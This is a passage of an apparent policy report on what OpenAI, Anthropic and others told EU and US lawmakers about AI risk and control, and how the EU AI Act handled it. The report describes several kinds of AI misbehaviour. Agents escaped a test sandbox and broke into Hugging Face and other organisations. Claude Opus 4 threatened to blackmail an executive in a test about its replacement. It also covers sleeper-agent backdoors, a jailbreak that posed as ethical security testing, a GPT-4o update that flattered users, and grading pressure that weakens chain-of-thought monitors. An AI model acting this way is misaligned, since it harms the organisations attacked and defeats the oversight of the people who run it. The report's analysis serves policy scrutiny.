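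OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council. The public did not see it until June 2023, when TIME published it with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), having obtained it through freedom of information requests. It was a written submission, so nobody from OpenAI took an oath, and no committee questioned the company about it in public. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views. If so, even the lobbyists' code of conduct may not have applied to the paper, because the code exempts requested expertise.

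### A legal category and an ordinary word

"High-risk" was a legal term in the draft Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed purposes, such as recruiting staff and assessing students, and placed heavy duties on companies that made systems for those purposes. GPT-3 had no particular purpose, so OpenAI's sentence was nearly true by definition. An official who took "high-risk" in its everyday sense would have read the sentence as the much bolder claim that the model posed little danger until somebody chose a dangerous use for it.

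By the time OpenAI wrote, the definition was in doubt. In June 2022 the French government, which was chairing the Council, had proposed rules for general-purpose systems. A developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies to ignore possible misuse. The objection is a good one, because a company that studied misuse carefully would lose an exemption it would have kept by not studying misuse at all.

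OpenAI suggested replacing that condition. A developer would be exempt if it did three things:

1. exclude high-risk uses in its instructions
2. periodically assess how people might misuse the system
3. take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

This removes the incentive to avoid looking for risks, but it would also exempt a developer that had found serious risks and taken measures that turned out to be inadequate. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate".

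OpenAI did describe some real control over its customers. It offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, so it could review sign-ups, monitor use and cut off repeat abusers. It would not support an employer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who wanted help wording a job advertisement that a person would check before publishing. These controls could stop a customer, but they are little evidence of whether the model is predictable. OpenAI's proposed wording also did not limit the exemption to models that a company runs itself, so a developer that published its model's weights could have claimed it too, despite having no customers to cut off.

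### If risk comes from use

Suppose a restaurant and an immigration office use the same model for translation, and it occasionally drops the word "not". The restaurant may serve meat to a vegetarian, while the immigration office may misread an asylum interview and send somebody back to a country that will imprison them. The model is the same, so the difference in risk comes from the use, which the customer knows far more about than the developer does. On this view, the immigration office should have to test the system, supervise it and keep records, but the restaurant and the developer should not.

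Google and Microsoft had made the same case to EU officials, according to Perrigo, and IBM would make it to the US Senate the following May. In an October 2022 paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government also argued that developers "may have limited visibility" of what customers do with a general-purpose system. It concluded that requiring all developers to meet the Act's risk-management duties would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible.

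That argument fits a developer that has published its model's weights. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had just told the same officials that it monitored and audited the applications its customers built.

### Faults that travel with the model

The immigration office may discover that the model drops the word "not", but it can't retrain the model, and neither can the hospital or the court that bought the same one. If 5,000 organisations build on a model and the law gives duties only to them, each has to find the fault separately, and most can then only work around it. The developer could find the fault once and repair it for everyone. But developers can't foresee every use, and some faults show up only in a particular setting, so there is reason to give duties both to developers and to the organisations that build on their models.

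A general model also has the same abilities whatever it is used for. A law aimed at businesses that deploy the model would miss an individual who asks it for help with a poison. OpenAI's own practice reflected this. On 31 March 2023, six months after the white paper, its staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. According to the Commission's record, they said that "instructions to AI can be adjusted" so that it refuses to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. Developers can make such adjustments, but, as Perrigo pointed out, researchers had shown that the right prompts could get round ChatGPT's refusals. Whether or not the refusals held, OpenAI had to make the adjustments itself, before it knew what any particular user wanted.

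The strongest challenge to the argument that risk depends on how a model is used came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that had no customers. OpenAI could fairly be described as the user, and testing a model's hacking skills as a risky use. But the EU's list of high-risk uses didn't include such testing, and OpenAI was running the test to find out what the model could do.

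### The model OpenAI did not mention

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, before it sent the white paper. The paper discusses GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E and the programming model Codex, all of which OpenAI had already released. Companies don't usually describe unreleased products to regulators, and there is no sign that anyone asked OpenAI about its unreleased models.

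Still, the exemption OpenAI wanted would also have covered GPT-4. A developer cannot use instructions to rule out tendencies such as power-seeking, which worried OpenAI in the system card. OpenAI may not have had such worries yet in September 2022, because it had only just begun testing GPT-4. It correctly warned in the white paper that "currently unknown high risk use cases will continue to emerge", but it still attributed the risk to how a model is used.

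### What the Act did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. It became harder to argue that the law could leave responsibility for general-purpose models to the customers who used them. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 gave their developers a separate and shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME that it supported a separate category.

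OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The Parliament's version did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It also left out a proposal to classify systems as high-risk if their text could pass for a human's. Leufer thought a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Google, Microsoft and the US government also sought similar changes, so it is unclear how much of this was due to OpenAI.

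The final Act of 2024 regulates both uses and models.

| What the Act regulates | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | The maker of the system and the organisation using it | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight |
| General-purpose models | The model's developer | Document the model, inform businesses that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
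| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | All of the above, and also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |

Under the Act, a business that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of that system's maker. The original developer must supply information to help, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This is recognisably the exemption OpenAI argued for. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, as the last row of the table shows. These were two of the three conditions OpenAI had offered to meet in 2022 in return for an exemption.

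### GPT-3 and the computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A standard estimate allows about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

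6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

This is about 3% of the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a much lower mark, 10²³ operations, as an indication that a model able to generate text or images is general-purpose. GPT-3 used about three times that much. If OpenAI released it for the first time today, the company would have to meet the basic duties but, by the computation test, not the stricter ones.

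The EU ended up largely agreeing with OpenAI about GPT-3 but disagreed about later models. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, though OpenAI has not published the figure.

Computation is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can pick up some of its abilities with little computation. The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses none. The advantage of using computation is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

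### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act says little about how developers should assess systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act "another way".

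The safety chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. A recruiter or an exam board cannot cause these by choosing the wrong use for a model. The misuse OpenAI discussed in 2022, such as deepfakes, always involved a person who wanted to do something wrong.

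OpenAI signed the whole Code. Most of its large competitors had done the same by August 2025.

| Company | Position in August 2025 | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral | Signed all three chapters | Varied; Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency and safety |
| Google | Signed all three chapters | Hoped it would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worried that the Act and Code could slow Europe down |
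| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Supported AI safety, but called the copyright rules overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
| Meta | Refused | Said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

Even xAI, which objected to much of the Code, accepted the chapter that lists loss of control as a risk. Meta refused to sign the Code but still had to comply with the Act.

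Companies that sign promise to assess risks, but somebody still has to check their assessments. In a November 2026 open letter, three policy organisations complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for instance, computing power and test results. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the 140 staff at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, worked on AI safety. The office was due to gain another 38 people as enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026).

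### Anthropic and the Parliament in 2026

On 6 May 2026 the European Parliament's internal market committee discussed the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model with officials from the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic did not attend, citing the "short notice" of the invitation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament (MEP), called this "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Other MEPs complained about the law and urged the Commission to act quickly, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

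Anthropic did attend a hearing on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Lawmakers doubted that he could answer questions about policy. SC Media reported that he also seemed to be reading out his answers, which prompted questions about whether an AI had written them. Van Sparrentak said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

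If MEPs had wanted to know how far Anthropic could control its models, a technical witness might have been a better choice. Van Sparrentak came close to asking about this when she asked what the company was doing to keep people in Europe safe and to stop the model falling into the wrong hands. In White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Greenberg's answers are mainly about defence and cooperation. He described Project Glasswing, in which about 150 organisations used Anthropic's models to look for weaknesses in software and found more than 10,000 in the first month. He also warned that competitors would have models with similar abilities within months. The committee learned useful facts about what the models could do to other people's systems, but little about what might happen if a model acted without anyone's permission.

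Greenberg could not have told the MEPs about two incidents. OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems until the day before the hearing, and Anthropic had not yet discovered its own incident from January.

### The first enforcement and the research exemption

Developers have had to comply with the Act's rules for new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, order recalls and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

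The rules for high-risk uses are further behind. For example, the duty of certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights now begins on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. OpenAI had wanted the EU to rely on rules like these. If legislators had followed all of its advice, the AI Office would have had much less to enforce in the summer the agents escaped.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received one. The Act lets the Commission fine a company that answers such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That is a far greater risk than developers faced in 2022, when the most likely penalty for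 misleading Brussels about their models was losing their place on the lobbying register.

In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked the most advanced developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder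 to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings may follow as early as December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. In October, lawyers questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during tests, before the model was on sale. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's position looks stronger for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than for those on the research model. That distinction would be odd, since both groups took the same test and escaped the same sandbox.

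If the exemption does protect the companies, the law will have kept a version of OpenAI's 2022 argument, that a model poses no regulated risk until somebody offers it for use. The victims would then need another way to hold the developer responsible. A proposed EU directive on AI liability might have provided one, but the EU withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who wants the EU to try again.

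## Anthropic, 2023 to 2025: a company that warned about control

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, mostly told Congress that nobody yet knew how to control AI reliably, whereas most companies in the earlier cases told legislators that they had some aspect of AI under control. Anthropic's warnings need the same checking as other companies' reassurances. Its witnesses also offered some reassurances, a few of which conflict with the warnings.

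### Amodei in July 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified under oath on 25 July 2023 before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei*, Amodei (2023) grouped the dangers of AI by how soon they might arise. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation already existed. In two to three years, people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, AI systems might become harder to control as they became more autonomous and better able to act on the outside world. He told the senators that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological danger, but perhaps not by much.

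Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's methods were imperfect. The company uses *constitutional AI*, in which developers write principles and one copy of a model helps train another to follow them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei said the principles included an instruction not to generate misinformation, but added, "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles." His written testimony referred to "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized". Because of this difficulty, he wrote, strict safety tests might substantially slow AI development, and that might be necessary.

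Amodei wanted Congress to make companies test their models before release. But he told Senator Blumenthal that developers would probably, at least once and perhaps repeatedly, test a model and wrongly conclude that it was safe, so he also supported a way to recall or modify models after release. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in 2025, when a GPT-4o update did well on the company's standard tests but turned out to flatter users. Amodei did not mention that a test could itself do damage, as happened when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during security exercises.

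He was more confident about models that a company runs itself, since the company can monitor and alter them. Once a company has released a model in an uncontrolled way, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Less than four months later, Baroness Stowell raised almost the same issue with Meta, which did not give the same answer.

Amodei thought it was "all going to work out well" once regulators could measure a particular model's dangers. That is a big condition, since he had told the senators earlier in the hearing that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

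### Clark in June 2025

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified to a House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he warned that AI systems could do things their creators had not intended, and gave an example from his own company. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional firm, and had given it emails implying that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair.

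Clark said models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in tests. He called this an extreme experiment and said nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. Then he said, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

Clark didn't say how Anthropic would manage it. When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark replied, "You shouldn't be worried." He said AI companies do this safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. Companies that publish their safety research deserve more trust than those that hide it, but the public may still have good reason to worry.

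Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown something like this was possible. Developers can build in a *sleeper agent*, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase triggers it. Finding one is very hard. Clark estimated that testing a single model would take one of Anthropic's teams a month, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

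Clark presented sleeper agents as a danger of Chinese models, but hidden behaviour is no easier to find in American ones. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he concluded that the difficulty of testing for some risks "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". A legislator could just as reasonably conclude that developers should have to provide more evidence, because outsiders can't easily check their claims.

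On regulation, Clark asked for less than Amodei had. In 2023 Amodei had suggested that Congress require all new and more powerful models to pass safety tests before deployment. When Representative Ro Khanna asked Clark whether some high-risk uses should face mandatory third-party checks, Clark said it was too early to decide. He said people first had to design tests they could agree on, ideally within a year. That order had some justification, since Amodei himself had warned that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp. But Clark expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, so his timetable would have left Congress only a few months to turn the tests into law.

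He also contradicted himself about whether safety conflicts with speed. When Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether getting safety right might slow America down, Clark said Anthropic had not seen a trade-off so far, and that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars. Later he told Khanna that mandatory checks illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". Amodei's written testimony supports the second answer.

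### Graham in December 2025

Logan Graham runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. On 17 December 2025 he told two House subcommittees, under oath, about hackers who had used Claude to spy on governments and companies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and believed that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) gives the sequence:

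1. A human operator gave Claude the targets, about 30 in all.
2. Claude examined several of them at once and reported back.
3. On the operator's instructions, it used other people's software to look for weaknesses.
4. It tried to exploit these, searched for valuable information and sorted what it found by its value as intelligence.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Most of the break-ins failed. Claude also frequently made things up, such as credentials.

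The hackers got round Anthropic's safeguards partly by falsely presenting the work to Claude as ethical security testing. In June, Clark had told the House that "through careful testing and control, we can mitigate these risks", and that Chinese models lacked such protections. Three months later, hackers whom Anthropic linked to China were using Claude. The campaign doesn't prove Clark wrong, because he claimed only that the risks could be mitigated and was talking mainly about biology, but it gave any member of Congress who remembered his statement reason to be surprised.

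Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It banned the accounts, strengthened its safeguards and alerted the victims and the authorities. It could do this because the hackers were using a model on its servers, the kind of control Amodei had described in 2023. By then, the hackers had succeeded against a handful of targets.

Graham called the campaign "one data point on a trendline" and told the subcommittees that AI models might enable attacks on an unprecedented scale despite strong safeguards. He did not promise that the improved safeguards would stop the next group.

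### The biological forecast

Amodei's forecast about biology is the easiest of Anthropic's warnings to check, because he gave it a timeframe. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts, testing whether AI could supply specialist knowledge that people cannot get from Google or textbooks. Models in 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out a large-scale attack.

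In his written testimony, he made this conditional on nobody putting "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place. He left the condition out of his opening statement but repeated it at the end of the hearing. He named 2025 and 2026 as the years to focus on, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints "we're going to have a really bad time".

The period two to three years after the hearing runs from July 2025 to July 2026. On 22 May 2025, two months before it began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy requires these for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Classifiers check conversations for dangerous content as they happen, and tighter security makes the model's parameters harder to steal.

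The timing is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks, because Anthropic described the measures as precautionary. It had ruled out that kind of help from every earlier model and could no longer do so for Opus 4, but it had not established that Opus 4 could give it. A developer may be unable to rule out a danger because the model is dangerous or because the tests are inadequate. Anthropic had also made the forecast, set the threshold and run most of the tests itself.

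Clark gave the House some of the scores a month later. On a set of evaluations related to pandemic pathogens, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, scored about 50 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May with Opus 4, scored over 80. Such scores are a better measure of what a model knows than of what a beginner could do with its help in a laboratory.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested beginners in the summer of 2025, in a randomised trial with 153 participants. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main series of laboratory tasks. The AI group did a little better on most of the individual tasks, but this may have been due to chance. At the start of Amodei's period, AI had not turned novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial didn't measure how much AI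 would help a trained biologist, and developers have released much stronger models since.

The part about guardrails is harder to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had few guardrails. Its updated R1 model refused only 4 of 24 biological weapons questions that experts had rated as concerning, but it scored only about 22 on the pathogen evaluations. The two Claude 4 models were more capable and refused 13 and 12 of the 24 questions.

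In a written question after the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens said that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark included the figures of 13 and 12 in his September 2025 answers for the record but didn't point out that they contradicted her. He did write that Anthropic's expertise in national security was limited compared with the government's.

In his June testimony, Clark had put R1 about six months behind the best American models on some of these tests. If freely downloadable models have stayed roughly that close, models about as capable as Opus 4 have been available since early 2026, and anyone can run them without Anthropic's classifiers. Amodei had warned about this too, writing that bad actors might repurpose open models even if responsible companies protected their own.

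Nobody has reported a large biological attack that relied on AI. This doesn't settle whether Amodei's forecast was right, because he was predicting what people would be able to do, and very few people want to carry out such an attack. He was about right on when developers would have to start taking the risk seriously, but the public evidence doesn't show that AI can now supply "all the missing pieces".

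### Anthropic's claim that the risk is low

Anthropic made its most precise claims about control in its own risk reports rather than to Congress. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It rated the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment very low in February 2026. In August it raised the rating to low, though it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

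The August rating applies as of 15 July 2026 and also covers models that Anthropic used only internally. It concerns catastrophes, so it could be right even if a model cheated on its tasks or broke into a company's database. But only eight days after 15 July, Anthropic began a search of its records that uncovered three break-ins it had not known about.

A developer might argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe because training gave it acceptable aims, because staff and monitors could catch it in time, or because it isn't capable enough to cause one. In October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

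METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is that the models are not capable enough to do the harm. That is the least durable of the reasons, because Anthropic's business is to make its models more capable.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and finding no such risk is reassuring only if the methods have been shown to work. METR could therefore think Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but its argument inadequate.

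Anthropic showed METR examples that it had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might help someone evade the monitors, but a legislator who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view. This was METR's second serious complaint of the year. In May, METR (2026) had found that a different part of the February report, about AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

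In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the unflattering disclosures in its August report but finds some of them alarming. One is that agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Another is that Anthropic had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading pressure during training. If a model's chain of thought affects its grade, the model may learn to write what pleases the grader, and monitors that read the chain of thought will then be less likely to catch the model misbehaving. Anthropic cannot yet rely on examining the model's internals instead, because its own interpretability team says the tools for doing so are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

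Clark had reassured Dunn by saying that companies publish their safety research. Anthropic did publish its research, and it gave outsiders more access than most companies do. METR and Mowshowitz then found several causes for concern.

### Who gains from a warning

In October 2025 Clark published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people to a child afraid of shapes in a dark room, except that when they turned on the light, the creatures were real. He said AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", which is nearly the opposite of what Altman had told the Senate in 2023.

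David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to bend regulation to its own advantage. A month later, when Anthropic published its account of the Chinese hackers, Yann LeCun similarly accused people of using dubious studies to frighten legislators into regulating open models out of existence.

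Other companies had an interest in Anthropic keeping quiet. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Hill that when a major company accepts regulation, it makes the rest of the industry "look selfish", and that the case against regulation depends on everyone in the industry taking the same position (*Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, 2025).

Anthropic stood to gain from much of what its witnesses asked for. Export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors. Restrictions on large open models would hurt companies such as Meta more than Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights. In his written testimony, Clark also asked the government to give every federal employee an AI assistant and to buy directly from AI labs, and he praised the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to intelligence agencies. A company can sincerely believe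 its product is dangerous and still want the government to buy it, but legislators should notice when both appear in the same document.

Amodei replied to the accusations on 21 October 2025, saying that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. The California law that Anthropic had supported exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had helped to propose that exemption. These points answer the charge about start-ups well, but they don't address the advantage Anthropic might gain over large competitors or over companies that publish their models.

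In his 2023 testimony, he had addressed a more basic question, why someone who thought AI so dangerous would develop it. He gave three reasons: the benefits of AI, the danger of leaving it to America's adversaries, and the advantage of having the most powerful models to work with when developing safety methods. All three may be sound, but they are also reasons to keep developing AI almost regardless of how large the risk becomes, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in doing so.

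A self-serving warning can still be true. The hackers did use Claude, and Amodei's warning about unreliable tests was correct regardless of who benefited from it. A company's self-interest is a better reason to doubt the policies it recommends than the facts it reports, especially when those facts embarrass it. It also helps to check whether the company acts on its warnings when doing so would hurt its interests.

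### Six weeks' delay

Amodei announced such a step on 30 November 2026, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

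The delay probably puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, which counts against the view that its warnings are only marketing. The delay is also more consistent with Amodei's 2023 statement that safety might require a slowdown than with Clark's 2025 claim that there was no trade-off.

The six-week training delay will do little to slow AI as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay doesn't bind its competitors. Six weeks may still be enough for Anthropic to fix particular security weaknesses before it trains the model, if it knows what they are.

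## What AI companies told US lawmakers in 2025 and 2026

Executives of four companies asked the Senate not to slow them down. Seven weeks later, Jack Clark told the House that a fifth company, Anthropic, had seen no trade-off between safety and speed. Fourteen months after the Senate hearing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and members of Congress began asking harder questions, mostly by letter. OpenAI answered some of the questions, often by referring to material it had already published.

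### "Winning the AI Race"

The Senate Commerce Committee called its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman and Brad Smith, who had both testified in 2023, appeared with Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. They talked mostly about electricity, chips, building permits and China, according to the transcript, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Senator Tim Sheehy joked that he slept better knowing the witnesses were "behind the wheel", then asked what they needed from the government in five words or fewer. Smith wanted more electricians and broader AI education, Su wanted policies to help the industry run faster, and nobody mentioned safety.

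No senator asked whether a developer might lose control of its models. John Fetterman came closest when he asked Altman about the singularity. Altman said some people used that word for the point when AI tools start helping to create their successors. He found the prospect exciting, but said the tools would do things "that we can't quite wrap our heads around" and called for "humility and some caution".

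In 2023 Altman called GPT-4 a tool that people had a great deal of control over. By 2025 the word "tool" was much less informative about control, because he was using it for systems that would help build their successors and that, by his own account, nobody fully understood.

### Altman and Smith on prior approval

Cruz, who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He said American companies needed training data, infrastructure and freedom to build products people want. Smith agreed and also warned against "pre-approval requirements" at the state level.

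Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models after tests for dangerous abilities, and could revoke those licences. Licensing is a form of prior approval, but Altman didn't tell Cruz that he had once proposed a narrower version of it, or that such a version might be a good idea. Cruz's question was certainly loaded, and Altman could say that he had never wanted a heavy-handed approval process.

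Altman explained his change of mind when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said it was not and that some policy was good, but experience had made him more afraid that policy "could go too far". He added that people want to trust a product the way they trust an aircraft, without having to test it themselves. Passengers can trust airliners this way largely because a regulator must certify each type before airlines may carry passengers in it.

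Altman was also the witness least enthusiastic about official standards. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and he wanted a single, light federal framework instead of 50 state ones. He didn't say what that framework should require of a developer whose model failed a safety test.

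Smith's position was less clear. In 2023 he had wanted AI that controls critical infrastructure to run only in licensed data centres. At this hearing he warned against pre-approval, but at the end he said the federal government should lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". The two statements can be reconciled, because a review need not give the government power to block a release, but nobody asked him how he reconciled them.

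### What they said about testing and repairs

Senator John Hickenlooper asked whether voluntary checks by independent evaluators could help validate a company's own tests. Altman said outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve. "We're very proud of our safety record on the whole," he said, though he acknowledged it was not perfect.

Ten days earlier, OpenAI had begun withdrawing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It had released the update despite some expert testers' doubts. Testers do find problems, as Altman said, but that helps only if the company acts on their findings. No senator mentioned the episode, although OpenAI had published its account less than a week before the hearing.

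Smith said that OpenAI tested its models, a safety board it shared with Microsoft decided whether they were safe to deploy, and a second board at Microsoft examined the products built on them. He said that teams of testers attacked the products' features, and that Microsoft released a product only when the results were satisfactory. His description of the procedure may well have been accurate, but Microsoft had run early trials of GPT-4 in India before the shared board's review.

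When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about AI from hostile countries, Smith said Microsoft had banned its staff from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's app. But he said that because DeepSeek's model was open, Microsoft could analyse it and "change the code in the model" to "remove the harmful side effects", a claim nobody questioned.

Microsoft could retrain the model, and that may have made it behave better. But retraining is not like correcting code, and Microsoft could not have shown that every harmful tendency was gone. Smith's answer would have been sound if he had said "reduce" instead of "remove".

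Altman was more careful about some harms. He told Klobuchar that he did not believe anyone could stop people generating deepfakes, partly because open models exist. He volunteered to Senator Bernie Moreno that people were increasingly turning to AI for emotional support, and that this needed watching "very carefully".

### Letters after the July incidents

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next three months, members of Congress sent at least these letters about AI incidents and safety:

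| Date | Who wrote | To | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez | OpenAI | A briefing | None |
| 10 August | Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | OpenAI | The logs, and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
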